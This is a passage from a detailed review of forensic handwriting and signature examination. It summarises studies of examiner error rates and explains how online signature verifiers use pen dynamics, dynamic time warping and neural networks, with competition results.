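Hicklin and colleagues count only firm wrong answers as errors, which gives 3.1% false "written" and 1.1% false "not written" conclusions. Adding qualified wrong answers raises these rates to 7.9% and 3.2%.

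Natural variation also affects examiners' confidence. In the table, they gave a firm answer on more than half of the same-writer sets but only about a third of the different-writer sets. In fingerprint work, excluding a person is usually easier than identifying one, because a clear difference can rule someone out. A handwriting examiner has to consider that the difference might be natural variation missing from the reference samples. Consistent with this, examiners attributed significantly more same-writer samples correctly when they had five pages of known writing instead of one, at least where the questioned text was long and its wording differed from the known writing. Having the same text in both samples also helped.

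The reliability of a "written" conclusion depends on how many cases really involve the same writer. In the study, examiners reached this conclusion about 17 times as often for same-writer sets as for different-writer sets. If half of all cases involved the same writer, about 95% of "written" conclusions would be correct. If only one case in ten did, about 66% would be. Courts do not usually know the proportion of same-writer cases, and it probably differs between kinds of case.

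Eight participants made 61 of the 114 false "written" conclusions, though nearly half of the participants made at least one. The participant who made the most had a false "written" rate of 24%. Examiners were also poor at noticing when they were at risk of error, since they had rated most of the comparisons that led to these errors as easy or very easy.

Hicklin and colleagues compared 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified before finishing it, with 23 who did not meet that standard. The better-trained group gave firm conclusions 35% of the time and the other group 60%, so the less-trained examiners gave more right answers and more wrong ones. When the better-trained examiners concluded "written", they were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others. Years of experience had no detectable link with performance.

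Twins' writing was the hardest to tell apart. The Department of Justice cites earlier studies of more than 200 sets of twins in which trained examiners could distinguish all the twins' writing. Hicklin and colleagues included ten pairs of twins, and the false "written" rate on these was 8.7%, against 2.5% for other pairs of writers. On one pair of twins, 13 of 48 examiners said "written" and 19 said "probably written". The study team had cropped that sample to remove the date and the word "From", which made the comparison harder.

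When examiners unknowingly saw the same set twice, they gave exactly the same conclusion 68% of the time. Two different examiners gave the same conclusion 40.4% of the time and were within one step of each other 84.5% of the time. Only 1.2% of the pairs were directly opposite firm conclusions, so most disagreement was about how strong the evidence was.

The study left out verification, the last step of ACE-V. When one examiner wrongly said "written", another examiner reached the same false conclusion only 7.9% of the time, so a second examiner working blind should catch most of these errors, but not in a case like the difficult pair of twins, where two-thirds of the examiners leaned toward the wrong conclusion.

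In *United States v. Johnsted*, a federal judge excluded an expert's testimony because tests had not shown that examiners could reliably compare hand printing. The study by Hicklin and colleagues later found no link between writing style and errors.

They did not test signatures or imitations. As far as they knew, everyone had written the samples freely and naturally, and they told the examiners so. The study therefore answers the National Research Council's criticism for ordinary handwriting but does not affect its exception for forgery.

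### Tests with signatures

The evidence on forged signatures comes from smaller studies. In *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001), Moshe Kam and colleagues gave examiners and laypeople six known signatures by one person and six unknown ones, without saying how many were genuine. Examiners accepted a non-genuine signature 0.49% of the time, compared with 6.47% for laypeople. They rejected a genuine one 7.05% of the time, compared with 26.1% for laypeople. The laypeople's answers did not differ significantly across three payment schemes, so lack of effort probably does not explain the gap.

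These examiners erred in the opposite direction from those in the study by Hicklin and colleagues. They were about 14 times as likely to reject a genuine signature as to accept a false one. Someone looking for forgeries has reason to distrust any unusual feature, and six references leave out much of a writer's natural variation.

Sita, Found and Rogers (2002) asked 17 examiners from Australia and New Zealand, three of them trainees, to classify 150 signatures as genuine, simulated or inconclusive. The examiners were wrong in 3.4% of their opinions, compared with 19.3% for 13 people with no training. Examiners were more often correct about the simulated signatures and more often inconclusive about the genuine ones. They did better on complex signatures, and their years of practice made no significant difference.

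The most impressive error rate comes from a 2003 trial that Found and Rogers ran with 20 government examiners, also from Australia and New Zealand. One university staff member wrote all the genuine signatures, as well as disguised ones and "auto-simulations", which are disguised signatures meant to look like someone else's forgery. Two other staff members, who had acted as forgers in earlier studies, copied the signature freehand. The trial's abstract gives a total of 250 questioned signatures, but the four groups add up to 260. Examiners gave separate opinions on who wrote each signature and on whether it was simulated or disguised.

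| Type of signature | Number | Correct about the writer | No opinion on the writer | Identified as simulated or disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Disguised | 21 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Auto-simulated | 21 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Simulated by a forger | 168 | 0% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Two of the 5,200 opinions about the writer were wrong (0.04%). Most of the examiners worked in groups of two or three, so the 20 of them returned only ten answer booklets. Both wrong opinions came from one pair who accepted one forgery as genuine, so they amount to a single mistake. The same pair gave all the undecided opinions on whether the forgers' signatures were simulations. The other 18 examiners recognised all 168 of those signatures as simulated or disguised.

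None of the examiners would say that someone other than the genuine writer had made a simulation. This was reasonable, because the genuine writer had also made simulations, and the ink did not show who had made which. In court, an examiner would therefore be able to say that a signature was false but could not rule out that the person named on it wrote it.

Examiners do worst on disguised signatures. Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024), in *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, had 45 examiners from nine countries and 101 novices judge nine signature comparisons online. Participants correctly detected only 11% of disguised signatures, however complex the signatures were. Examiners in the 2003 trial also missed the disguises, but they still recognised the writer because the disguises were so slight that the signatures looked normal.

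An earlier study, *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise* (Dyer, Found and Rogers, 2008), had more encouraging results. It tested eight examiners and 12 other people and found that the examiners could tell one person's disguised signatures from forgeries. The examiners had to choose between disguise and forgery, which is easier than noticing a disguise without being told there might be one.

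Scurich and colleagues found that results for the other signatures depended on complexity. Specificity is the share of cases outside a category that people correctly exclude from it.

| Complexity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 73% |
| Medium | 79% | 95% |
| High | 79% | 83% |

The examiners beat the novices on signatures of medium and high complexity but not on simple ones. The experiment had nine comparisons, so one odd signature could shift any of these figures, and the experimenters did not intend them as error rates for real cases. Still, the result suggests caution with short, simple signatures, which may not contain enough writing for examiners to use their expertise. Ratings of complexity are also partly subjective. In *Assessing the complexity of handwritten signatures* (2018), Stern, Angel and colleagues asked examiners to score seven signatures a second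 time. They estimated a correlation of 0.67 between an examiner's two scores, only slightly higher than the correlation between different examiners.

*Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015) reports a test in which 19 examiners and 26 laypeople compared six known documents with two questioned ones. The examiners made fewer errors than the laypeople and never labelled a genuine document as a simulation. Results were better when the forged texts were longer.

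### Why the error rates differ

Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, put the results of earlier studies on a common footing. Their averages, with the range across studies in brackets, were:

| | Examiners | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on handwritten texts | 2.84% (0.32–5.85%) | 21.40% (11.43–28.72%) |
| Errors on signatures | 2.50% (0–4.86%) | 19.55% (10.68–28%) |
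| Inconclusive answers overall | 21.96% | 8.13% |

Examiners clearly make fewer errors than laypeople, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from better judgment and how much from declining to answer. Examiners' rate of inconclusive answers varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 23.15 percentage points, which is larger than the average rate.

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* uses a study by Bird and colleagues on disguised handwriting to illustrate the problem. Professional examiners were correct on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%. Novices were correct more often (80%) but also wrong more often (12%), and were inconclusive on 8%. When inconclusive answers are left out, the examiners were wrong about 5% of the time and the novices 13%. But novices might narrow that gap by answering only when they felt very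 sure.

The 0.04% in the 2003 trial is an extreme case. It reflects two wrong opinions, which make up 0.15% of the firm opinions about who wrote the signatures. Those two are also 100% of the firm opinions about who wrote the forgeries, because the examiners gave no opinion on who wrote any of the others.

The scale of conclusions also matters. The Department of Justice quotes a 1997 study by Kam and colleagues in which more than 100 examiners wrongly declared a match in 6.5% of comparisons. That is about twice the 3.1% that Hicklin and colleagues reported, but the 1997 figure counted "strong probability" as a match. It is fairer to compare it with a number between 3.1% and 7.9%, which would put the two studies in rough agreement.

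A test's difficulty depends on how the samples are chosen. Hicklin and colleagues removed the easy pairs of different writers, so they probably reported more errors than a study that paired writers at random would have. The 2003 trial used one target signature and gave examiners 21 references and 260 questioned signatures, so they had the chance to learn that writer's habits very well. An examiner in a real case may have one questioned signature and a few references from a different decade.

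The forgers may matter most, but studies of examiners include less detail about them than about the examiners. The two forgers in the 2003 trial practised 15 times a day for a week, more than the volunteers in most forgery experiments. But they copied freehand, without tracing or machines, and the test included all 84 of each forger's attempts, even the bad ones, whereas a criminal would have submitted only the best.

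## How does a signature verifier use the movement of the pen?

An online verifier starts from a recording of the pen's position, its timing and usually its pressure. *On-Line Signature Verification Using Tablet PC* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2005) prints the start of a signature recorded on a Toshiba tablet. The last two columns below, calculated from the others, give the pen's average speed and direction since the previous measurement.

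| Time (ms) | x | y | Pressure | Speed (units per ms) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2454 | 3928 | 24 | | |
| 7.4 | 2441 | 3948 | 54 | 3.2 | 123° |
| 15.0 | 2430 | 3960 | 85 | 2.2 | 133° |
| 22.5 | 2419 | 3964 | 116 | 1.6 | 160° |
| 30.0 | 2408 | 3964 | 132 | 1.5 | 180° |
| 37.6 | 2408 | 3945 | 146 | 2.5 | 270° |
| 45.1 | 2404 | 3920 | 157 | 3.4 | 261° |

In less than a twentieth of a second, the pen slows to half its speed, turns a corner and speeds up again, while the pressure rises more than sixfold.

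Office tablets take 100 or 200 measurements a second (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, *DeepSign*, 2020), so a three-second signature has several hundred entries. Phones and general-purpose tablets are slower and less regular, and an irregular clock can create variation that the writer did not produce. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an HP tablet, whose measurements came alternately about 3 and 12 milliseconds apart. Speeds calculated directly from its first few entries jump from 3.6 to 22.5 units per millisecond and then drop to 6.5, probably more because of the clock than the hand. They converted both tablets' recordings to an even 100 measurements a second by drawing straight lines between the recorded points. This loses little, because hand movements contain almost nothing faster than 20 to 30 cycles a second. The Toshiba still gave better results, and they suspected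 the HP's uneven timing was the reason.

### Time functions

Raw positions depend on where on the screen someone signs, so a verifier usually calculates other quantities from them. Researchers call these time functions, because each has a value at every instant. The winners of the signature verification competition that Tolosana and colleagues ran used twelve of them:

| Time function | Formula |
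|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical velocity | $\dot{x},\ \dot{y}$ |
| Speed | $v = \sqrt{\dot{x}^2 + \dot{y}^2}$ |
| Direction, with its cosine and sine | $\theta = \arctan(\dot{y}/\dot{x}),\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta$ |
| Pressure | $z$ |
| Change in speed, rate of turning | $\dot{v},\ \dot{\theta}$ |
| Radius of the curve, on a logarithmic scale | $\rho = \log(v/\dot{\theta})$ |
| Acceleration towards the inside of the curve | $c = v\,\dot{\theta}$ |
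| Total acceleration | $a = \sqrt{\dot{v}^2 + c^2}$ |

A dot over a symbol means its rate of change. A pen that moves at 100 mm per second and turns at 20 radians per second is drawing a curve with a radius of 5 mm. The verifier uses the cosine and sine of the pen's direction because the angle itself can jump from 359° to 0° when the direction has hardly changed.

Verifiers differ in which functions they use. The DeepSign network uses 23, including the ratio of a stroke's length to its width over a few samples. Another team in the competition started with 27 and used a search procedure to select the nine most useful.

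The verifier then normalises each function by subtracting its mean over the signature and dividing by its standard deviation. Someone who signs twice as large in the same time doubles every speed, but the normalised speeds are unchanged. This removes differences between devices and natural variation that does little to identify the signer. It also removes the average speed, which was a strong sign of forgery in the University of Kent experiment.

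### Comparing signatures of different lengths

Two signatures by the same person rarely have the same number of measurements, and a pause early in one shifts everything after it. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches the two series until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, credit the method to Sakoe and Chiba, who published it in the 1970s. *DsDTW*, a 2022 paper by the competition's winning team, calls it the de facto standard for verifying recorded signatures.

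Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be a time function of the reference signature and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the same function of the questioned one. DTW fills in a grid in which $r_{i,j}$ is the lowest total cost of aligning the first $i$ values of one with the first $j$ values of the other:

$$r_{i,j} = (x_i - y_j)^2 + \min\{\,r_{i-1,j},\ r_{i,j-1},\ r_{i-1,j-1}\,\}$$

The calculation starts from $r_{0,0} = 0$, with every other entry on the border infinite. The three terms in the minimum correspond to moving forward in the first series only, the second only, or both. The last entry, $r_{n,m}$, is the DTW cost. With twelve time functions, the squared difference becomes the sum of twelve squared differences.

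Suppose, as an invented example, that the speed in a reference signature is (1, 3, 1), so the pen starts slowly, speeds up and slows down. The real signer signs again and stays at the higher speed a little longer, giving (1, 3, 3, 1). A forger draws the same shape at an even pace, giving (2, 2, 2, 2). The grids of total costs are:

| Reference | Genuine: 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Forgery: 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
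| 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **0** | 3 | 3 | 3 | **4** |

The genuine signature has a distance of 0, because DTW matches both of its 3s to the single 3 in the reference. The forgery has a distance of 4, because each of its values differs from the reference by 1 and four values need at least four matches. Without the stretching, comparing the first three values one by one would give the genuine signature a distance of 4 and the forgery only 3, so the forgery would wrongly appear closer to the reference.

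DTW penalises some kinds of slowness more than others. A forger who matched the speeds but stopped in the middle to check the model, giving (1, 3, 0, 3, 1), would have a cost of 5, more than the even-paced forger. But one who copied the signature at exactly half speed throughout would have a cost of 0, since normalising restores the speeds and stretching hides the extra time. A verifier that combines normalisation with DTW therefore relies on forgers slowing down unevenly. They probably do, because they slow down most where they have to check the shape. Some verifiers also use information that normalising and stretching remove. One team in the competition, from Budapest, combined the DTW cost with the total signing time and the spread of the signature.

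### From distance to decision

The verifier now has a distance between the questioned signature and each reference, but it still needs to judge how much distance is normal for this signer. Li and Yang (2026), in *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba*, use the references themselves for this. Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be the references, $Y$ the questioned signature, $d$ the DTW cost and $D$ the average cost over all pairs of references. The score is

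$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(X_i, Y) + \min_i d(X_i, Y)\right)$$

and the verifier accepts the signature if the score is at or below a threshold. The first term measures how far the signature is from the references on average, and the second how far it is from the nearest one. The second term probably helps people who have more than one way of signing, since a signature can match one reference well and still be far from the others.

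The score accounts for the signer's own variation through $D$. Suppose a questioned signature has an average cost of 12 and a cost of 8 from the nearest reference. If the signer is consistent and $D$ is 4, the score is $(12 + 8)/\sqrt{4} = 10$. If the signer varies a lot and $D$ is 16, the score is $(12 + 8)/\sqrt{16} = 5$. With a threshold of 7, the verifier would reject the signature in the first case and accept it in the second.

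Dividing by the square root of $D$ corrects only part of the difference between signers. A new genuine signature is usually about as far from the references as they are from each other, so the first term comes to roughly $D/\sqrt{D} = \sqrt{D}$. That is 2 for the consistent signer and 4 for the variable one. With the same threshold for everyone, the variable signer would still fail more often. Li and Yang therefore let the threshold differ between writers. On signatures written with a stylus, their equal error rate (EER) was 2.44% with a single threshold and 0.76% with a separate threshold for each writer. The 0.76% figure depends on having forgeries of each writer's signature. A bank does not have these, so it could not set its thresholds as well.

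A verifier can also account for variation with a statistical model of the signer. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to five reference signatures. The model treats a signature as a series of stages, two in this case, and records the usual value and spread of each time function in each stage. The score is the average log-probability of the questioned signature's measurements under the model. If the values followed a simple bell curve, a deviation of 1 would lower a measurement's log-probability by 2 where the signer's standard deviation is 0.5, but by only 0.125 where it is 2. The model therefore penalizes deviations most heavily where the signer is most consistent. However, five signatures provide little evidence of how much a signer's measurements vary.

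Other verifiers use the references without measuring how much they vary. The DeepSign verifier compares the questioned signature with each of four references and averages the four results. *GAFSV-Net* reduces each signature to a list of numbers, averages the lists for the references and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the questioned signature's list. Averaging cancels out some of the natural variation, but nearly identical references and very different ones can have the same average.

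Most of these methods do not check whether a signature is too close to the references. The Budapest team's system, for example, gave its best possible score to any signature whose distance from the reference was smaller than the smallest distance between two genuine signatures in its development data. *SM-DTW* (Parziale, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) is a partial exception. It identifies the parts of a signature that the writer keeps stable, and its version of DTW penalises differences inside those parts and similarity outside them, where a genuine signature ought to vary.

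### Learning which differences matter

Plain DTW gives a difference the same weight whether it is a common kind of natural variation or a typical forger's mistake. The winning team in the competition trained a neural network to turn the twelve time functions into 64 new ones, then applied DTW to those. The network was trained to make the new functions similar for two signatures by the same person and different for a signature and its forgery.

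The training uses triplets of signatures: a genuine signature called the anchor, another genuine signature by the same person and a forgery. Li and Yang train their network in the same way, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum \Big( \big[\, d_\gamma(X_a, X_g) + \xi - d_\gamma(X_a, X_f) \,\big]_+ + \lambda\, \mathcal{V}_{\text{intra}} \Big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X_a, X_g, X_f$ | Anchor, genuine signature and forgery |
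| $d_\gamma$ | Soft-DTW cost, a smoothed version of the DTW cost |
| $\xi$ | Margin by which the forgery should be farther away |
| $[\ ]_+$ | Negative values count as zero |
| $\mathcal{V}_{\text{intra}}$ | Average cost between anchors and genuine signatures |
| $\lambda$ | Weight of that average |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | The set of triplets |

With a margin of 1, a genuine signature at distance 3 and a forgery at 3.5 give a first term of 0.5, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The first term is zero once the forgery is at least 1 farther away than the genuine signature. The second term still pulls one writer's signatures together after that, so training continues to reduce the effect of natural variation on the distances.

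A verifier is trained on signatures from different people than those it will later check. DeepSign, for example, has signatures from 1,084 people in its training set and from 442 others in its test set. The network can learn how people's signatures usually vary and what volunteer forgers usually get wrong, but not how a particular customer's signature varies. That information has to come from the customer's reference signatures and threshold. Some designs train on synthetic signatures instead of human forgeries.

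### Why training needs a smoothed version of DTW

Training a network means calculating how a tiny change in its output would change the loss. The minimum in the DTW formula makes this difficult. DTW uses only the single best alignment, and a tiny change in the series can make a different alignment the best one, at which point the calculated direction of improvement jumps. Cuturi and Blondel replaced the minimum with a soft minimum,

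$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1, \dots, a_n\} = -\gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-a_i/\gamma}$$

which takes every alignment into account but gives the cheap ones much more weight. The constant $\gamma$ controls the smoothing, and as it approaches zero the result becomes ordinary DTW.

In the pen-speed example, there are 25 ways to align a series of three values with one of four. With $\gamma = 1$, the soft-DTW cost is about −0.11 for the genuine signature and 1.83 for the forgery. Ordinary DTW gives 0 and 4, so the forgery still has the higher cost under soft-DTW, but by a smaller gap. The negative cost is a known flaw of soft-DTW. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that, with squared differences, the series with the lowest soft-DTW cost against a given series is never that series itself, and proposes a corrected version. The flaw does little harm to a verifier like Li and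 Yang's, which uses soft-DTW only during training and ordinary DTW to check signatures.

### Other designs

DeepSign's time-aligned recurrent network reverses the two steps. DTW first lines up the 23 time functions of the two signatures. A recurrent network, which processes a series one instant at a time and keeps a running memory, then compares them and produces a score between 0 and 1. Because the alignment is finished before the network starts, training does not need a smoothed version of DTW. The network can also learn that a difference at one point matters more than at another, whereas DTW adds up all the differences. With one reference signature, aligning first cut the EER against skilled forgeries from 8.5% to 4.2%, compared with 11.2% for DTW alone.

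The designs of 2025 and 2026 mostly try to capture relationships between distant parts of a signature. Yuan, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer*, treat each measured point as a node with two sets of links. One set joins points at most two steps apart in the same stroke. The other joins each point to its 35 nearest neighbours on the surface, even if the pen reached them at very different times, so the model can represent where strokes cross. A recurrent network handles the timing. On Chinese signatures with one reference, the combination had an EER of 8.16%, against 9.36% for the links alone and 10.24% for the recurrent network alone. But on handwritten strings of digits, with four references and a threshold for each writer, the links alone did better than the full model (1.42% against 1.78%).

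Yuan and colleagues also tried to make one threshold work for every writer. If the common threshold is 10 and the required margin is 2, training penalises any genuine pair with a distance above 8 and any forgery with a distance below 12. This did not remove the differences between writers. With four references, the full model's EER on Chinese signatures was 6.22% with a common threshold and 2.77% with a separate threshold for each writer.

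GAFSV-Net turns the pen's speed, its direction and the change in its pressure into images in which each pixel compares two instants in the signature. In one kind of image, the pixel's value is 0.87 if the normalised speed is −0.5 at the first instant and 0.5 at the second, and −0.87 if the speeds are swapped. A network already trained to recognise photographs then looks for patterns in these images. This lets the verifier use a large image network even though there are few signatures to train on, but the conversion resamples every signature to 512 points, so the total signing time is lost.

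Li and Yang's main addition is the path signature, a mathematical term that has nothing to do with signing one's name. It describes how several quantities change together over a short stretch of time, here eleven consecutive samples. The first level is the overall change in each quantity, and the second level records the order of the changes:

$$S^{(j,k)} = \int_{t_1 < t_2} dX^{j}_{t_1}\, dX^{k}_{t_2}$$

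Suppose that pressure and speed each rise by 1 during the window. The term for pressure followed by speed is 1 if the pressure rises before the speed and 0 if it rises after, although the overall changes are the same. A forger could easily get both changes right and their order wrong. On a collection of 100 writers, adding this description reduced the EER from 0.93% to 0.56%. The network that processes it keeps a running memory, as a recurrent network does, but goes through the signature both forwards and backwards. A forward-only version had an EER of 0.87%.

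### What is lost on a phone or in an image

Phones usually record only position and time when people sign with a finger, so a verifier that uses pressure needs a substitute value. The competition's winners used a constant 1, and DeepSign used zeros. With one reference, DeepSign's EER against skilled forgeries rose from 4.2% with a stylus to 13.8% with a finger, partly because it had trained only on stylus signatures. The competition's winning system trained on both kinds, but its EER still rose from 3.33% in the office test to 7.41% on phones.

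It is unclear how much of this comes from the missing pressure. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tested their verifier with and without pressure, including pressure made almost no difference on one tablet and helped only at some thresholds on the other. They suggested that the sensors were the cause, since the tablets could report 256 levels of pressure but most readings fell within a band of about 60. Pressure seems to help more on better equipment. GAFSV-Net's EER was 6.01% with all three of its signals and 8.63% without pressure.

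The pen's path through the air between strokes leaves no ink, so a forger can learn it only by watching the signer or a recording. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues showed their forgers an animation that drew this path in a different colour. On a phone, the recording jumps from the end of one stroke to the start of the next. Some verifiers discard the path even when they have it. The Budapest team, for example, deleted every zero-pressure measurement from the stylus signatures to reduce noise. In the development stage of the competition, its system did worse on stylus signatures than on finger signatures (7.74% against 5.81%), unlike the other leading systems, though the deletion may not be the reason.

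An image of a finished signature does not record the pen dynamics or the order of the strokes, and the tests of GAFSV-Net measured how much this matters. Against skilled forgeries, a network that saw only the shape of each signature had an EER of 15.68%, while the same type of network had 8.42% when it saw one kind of movement image. Against random forgeries, the two were almost equal, at 2.01% and 1.98%. Shape was therefore enough to tell different people's signatures apart, but much less useful for telling a signer from an imitator. The shape images recorded only where the pen had touched the surface, so a scan of real ink, in which pressure leaves some trace, might do slightly better.

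## How often do signature verifiers fail against human forgers?

The fairest way to compare verifiers is a competition in which every team gets the same signatures and only the organisers know which are forged. The winners' error rates have hardly changed since the first international competition in 2004, probably because the tests have become harder.

### The early competitions

That first competition, which Yeung, Chang and colleagues describe in *SVC2004*, ranked systems on 60 signers whose data the teams had never seen. For privacy, the organisers advised signers to invent a new signature and practise it. Each signer wrote 20 signatures on a tablet, in two sessions normally at least a week apart. At least four other contributors then produced 20 forgeries of each signer's signature, after watching a replay of it being written. Each system had five reference signatures per signer.

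The winner, from Sabanci University in Turkey, had an average EER of 2.84% against these forgeries, but its worst-case EER was 30%. The organisers suspected that people were less consistent with invented signatures than with their own.

In a second task, the same 60 signers' recordings also included pen pressure and angle. The winner's EER was almost the same (2.89%), and the organisers concluded that results were generally slightly better without the extra information. However, five of the eight systems ranked in both tasks did better with it, although three of those five came from one team.

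Two evaluations in 2009 produced lower error rates for richer recordings. In one, the best EER against skilled forgeries was 2.2% on a tablet and 4.97% on a handheld computer, according to Tolosana and colleagues. The other, run by Blankers, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2009), recorded the ink and the movement of each signature simultaneously, which makes it more useful for judging the value of pen dynamics. According to *Biometrics Recognition Using Deep Learning* (2019), the collection had genuine signatures from 100 writers and forgeries from 33. The best online system had an EER of 2.85%, and the best offline system 9.15%.

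The best program without movement data therefore made about three times as many errors. Some of that gap may come from weak image analysis rather than the missing movement data, because the online and offline programs used different methods. Forensic examiners who saw only the images reached an incorrect conclusion in 3.13% of cases, which suggests that the images contained information the offline programs missed.

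However, the examiners' figure isn't strictly comparable with an EER. A verifier at its EER has to accept or reject every signature, while examiners often decline to give an opinion on hard cases. An overall error rate also depends on the proportion of forgeries in the test, whereas an EER doesn't. For example, an examiner who wrongly rejects 6% of genuine signatures and accepts 1% of forgeries has an overall error rate of 3.5% if half the signatures are forged, but 1.5% if nine in ten are. The organisers of a 2011 competition introduced the likelihood ratio as a performance measure to put programs and examiners on a common scale.

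Another forensic competition shows how the mix of signatures in a test can affect error rates. TC11's *ICFHR 2010 Signature Verification Competition (4NSigComp2010)* describes a test with 100 questioned signatures, all in the name of one writer. Of these, 90 were freehand simulations by 34 forgers, 7 were disguised and 3 were normal genuine signatures. A program that rejected everything would have been right about all 90 simulations. With three normal genuine signatures, the false rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

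### A harder test

The largest competition began in 2021, and its website, SVC-onGoing, still accepts entries. Teams received DeepSignDB, a collection of about 70,000 signatures from 1,526 people, to develop their verifiers. The final test used two groups of new signers.

| | Office | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 75 | 119 |
| Device | One model of signature tablet, with a stylus | Signers' own phones (94 models), with a finger |
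| Sessions | 2, at least a week apart | 4 to 6, over at least three weeks |
| Genuine signatures per signer | 8 | At least 8 |
| Skilled forgeries per signer | 16, by 4 people | 16, by 4 people |

The phone users were unsupervised and could sign while standing or walking. In each group, half of the skilled forgeries were static and half were dynamic. The organisers used only the best forgeries, which they selected with machine learning. Saleem and Kovari (2021), in *K-Nearest Neighbour and Dynamic Time Warping for Online Signature Verification*, note that the organisers mixed skilled forgeries with random ones and that each system had one reference signature.

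| System | Stylus | Finger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (DTW on learned time functions) | 3.33% | 7.41% | 6.04% |
| DeepSign, entered by the organisers | 4.08% | 8.67% | 7.63% |
| Plain DTW, for comparison | 13.08% | 14.92% | 14.67% |

*EER in the final test, with skilled and random forgeries together*

The final stylus test was harder than the development data, judging by plain DTW, whose EER in development had been 7.71%. The winner's EER barely changed from its 3.32% in development, so its network had learned something that carried over to new people and a new collection. The Budapest team's system carried over less well, with its EER on finger signatures rising from 5.81% in development to 13.29% in the final test. The team had tuned its thresholds on the same signatures that produced the development score, and two of its members, Saleem and Kovari, add that some development comparisons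 had allowed four references.

At a stricter threshold that let it accept only 0.1% of forgeries, the winning system rejected around 20% of genuine stylus signatures and more than 40% of genuine finger signatures. These figures are rough because the office group had at most 1,200 skilled forgeries. Since 0.1% of that is about one signature, a single very good forgery could change the threshold a lot.

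### Skilled and random forgeries

The competition's headline EERs combine skilled and random forgeries, which are very different problems. On phones, the best EER was 8.77% against skilled forgeries alone and 3.30% against random ones, so the winner's headline EER of 7.41% doesn't show how well it handles either type. The same system would have had a lower EER if the test had included a larger share of random forgeries.

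The best method also depends on the kind of forgery. Against random forgeries, plain DTW beat every system in the competition, with EERs of 1.00% for the stylus, 3.30% for the finger and 2.58% for both. The neural networks did much better than DTW against skilled forgeries. Training a verifier to catch skilled forgeries seems to make it somewhat less accurate on random ones.

Later results also show higher error rates against skilled forgeries than against random ones. With four references, *GAFSV-Net* had an EER of 6.01% against skilled forgeries and 1.25% against random ones. Li and Yang list an earlier system whose EER on the MCYT-100 collection was 7.03% against skilled forgeries and 0.05% against random ones, so quoting only the second figure would understate its error against skilled forgeries by a factor of about 140.

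### How much have verifiers improved since?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly report results on DeepSignDB rather than on the competition's final test. The figures below are for skilled forgeries, with one threshold for all signers using the same kind of input.

| System | Stylus, 1 reference | Stylus, 4 references | Finger, 1 reference | Finger, 4 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSign (2020) | 4.2% | 3.3% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
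| DsDTW, the competition winner's method (2022) | 4.04% | 2.54% | 11.84% | 6.99% |
| Yuan and colleagues (2025) | 4.91% | 2.98% | 8.88% | 6.43% |
| *GAFSV-Net* (2026) | 9.41% | 6.01% | – | – |
| Li and Yang (2026) | – | 2.44% | – | 6.10% |

Verifiers have nearly stopped improving on stylus signatures. With four reference signatures, the lowest error rate fell from 2.54% to 2.44% in four years, and two of the newer systems did worse than the older one. Verifiers improved more on finger signatures, especially with one reference, but these remain much harder to verify.

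Even the gap between 2.54% and 2.44% is smaller than the differences that can arise when different teams test the same verifier. *GAFSV-Net* reports an EER of 2.43% for DeepSign with four stylus references, while Yuan and colleagues report 3.3%. For plain DTW, the two papers report 6.14% and 4.53%. The data can also matter more than the verifier. Li and Yang's system had an EER of 6.89% for finger signatures in one part of DeepSignDB and 0.36% in another, although both parts used the same model of tablet.

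Yuan and colleagues also report much lower EERs, such as 1.45% for a stylus and 2.54% for a finger with four references. They chose the reference signatures at random, repeated the test 20 times and kept the lowest EER. A bank can't do this, because it can't know in advance which of a customer's signatures will produce the fewest errors. The average of the 20 runs would have been a fairer result.

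### Signatures from different days

But the choice of references matters, in large part because of natural variation. Yuan and colleagues tested Chinese signatures written in two sessions at least 21 days apart. With four references and all signatures from the same session, their system had an EER of about 1.3%. When the test covered both sessions and the references were each signer's earliest signatures, the EER was 6.22%. The EER of the competition's winning method rose from 0.9% to 5.91%. When Yuan and colleagues chose references at random and kept the best of 20 runs, their system's EER fell to 2.14%, probably in part because the random choices included signatures from both sessions.

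An older experiment tested the number of references separately from the number of sessions they came from. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues (2009), in *Robustness of Signature Verification Systems to Imitators with Increasing Skills*, used signatures that 133 people had written in four sessions over four months. They gave an online verifier either four references from one session, four from three sessions, or twelve from three sessions. Its EER was 59% to 69% lower with twelve references than with four from one session, depending on the forgers' skill. Most of the improvement came from taking the four references from three sessions instead of one. With twelve references, the verifier did about equally well against forgers at the three higher skill levels.

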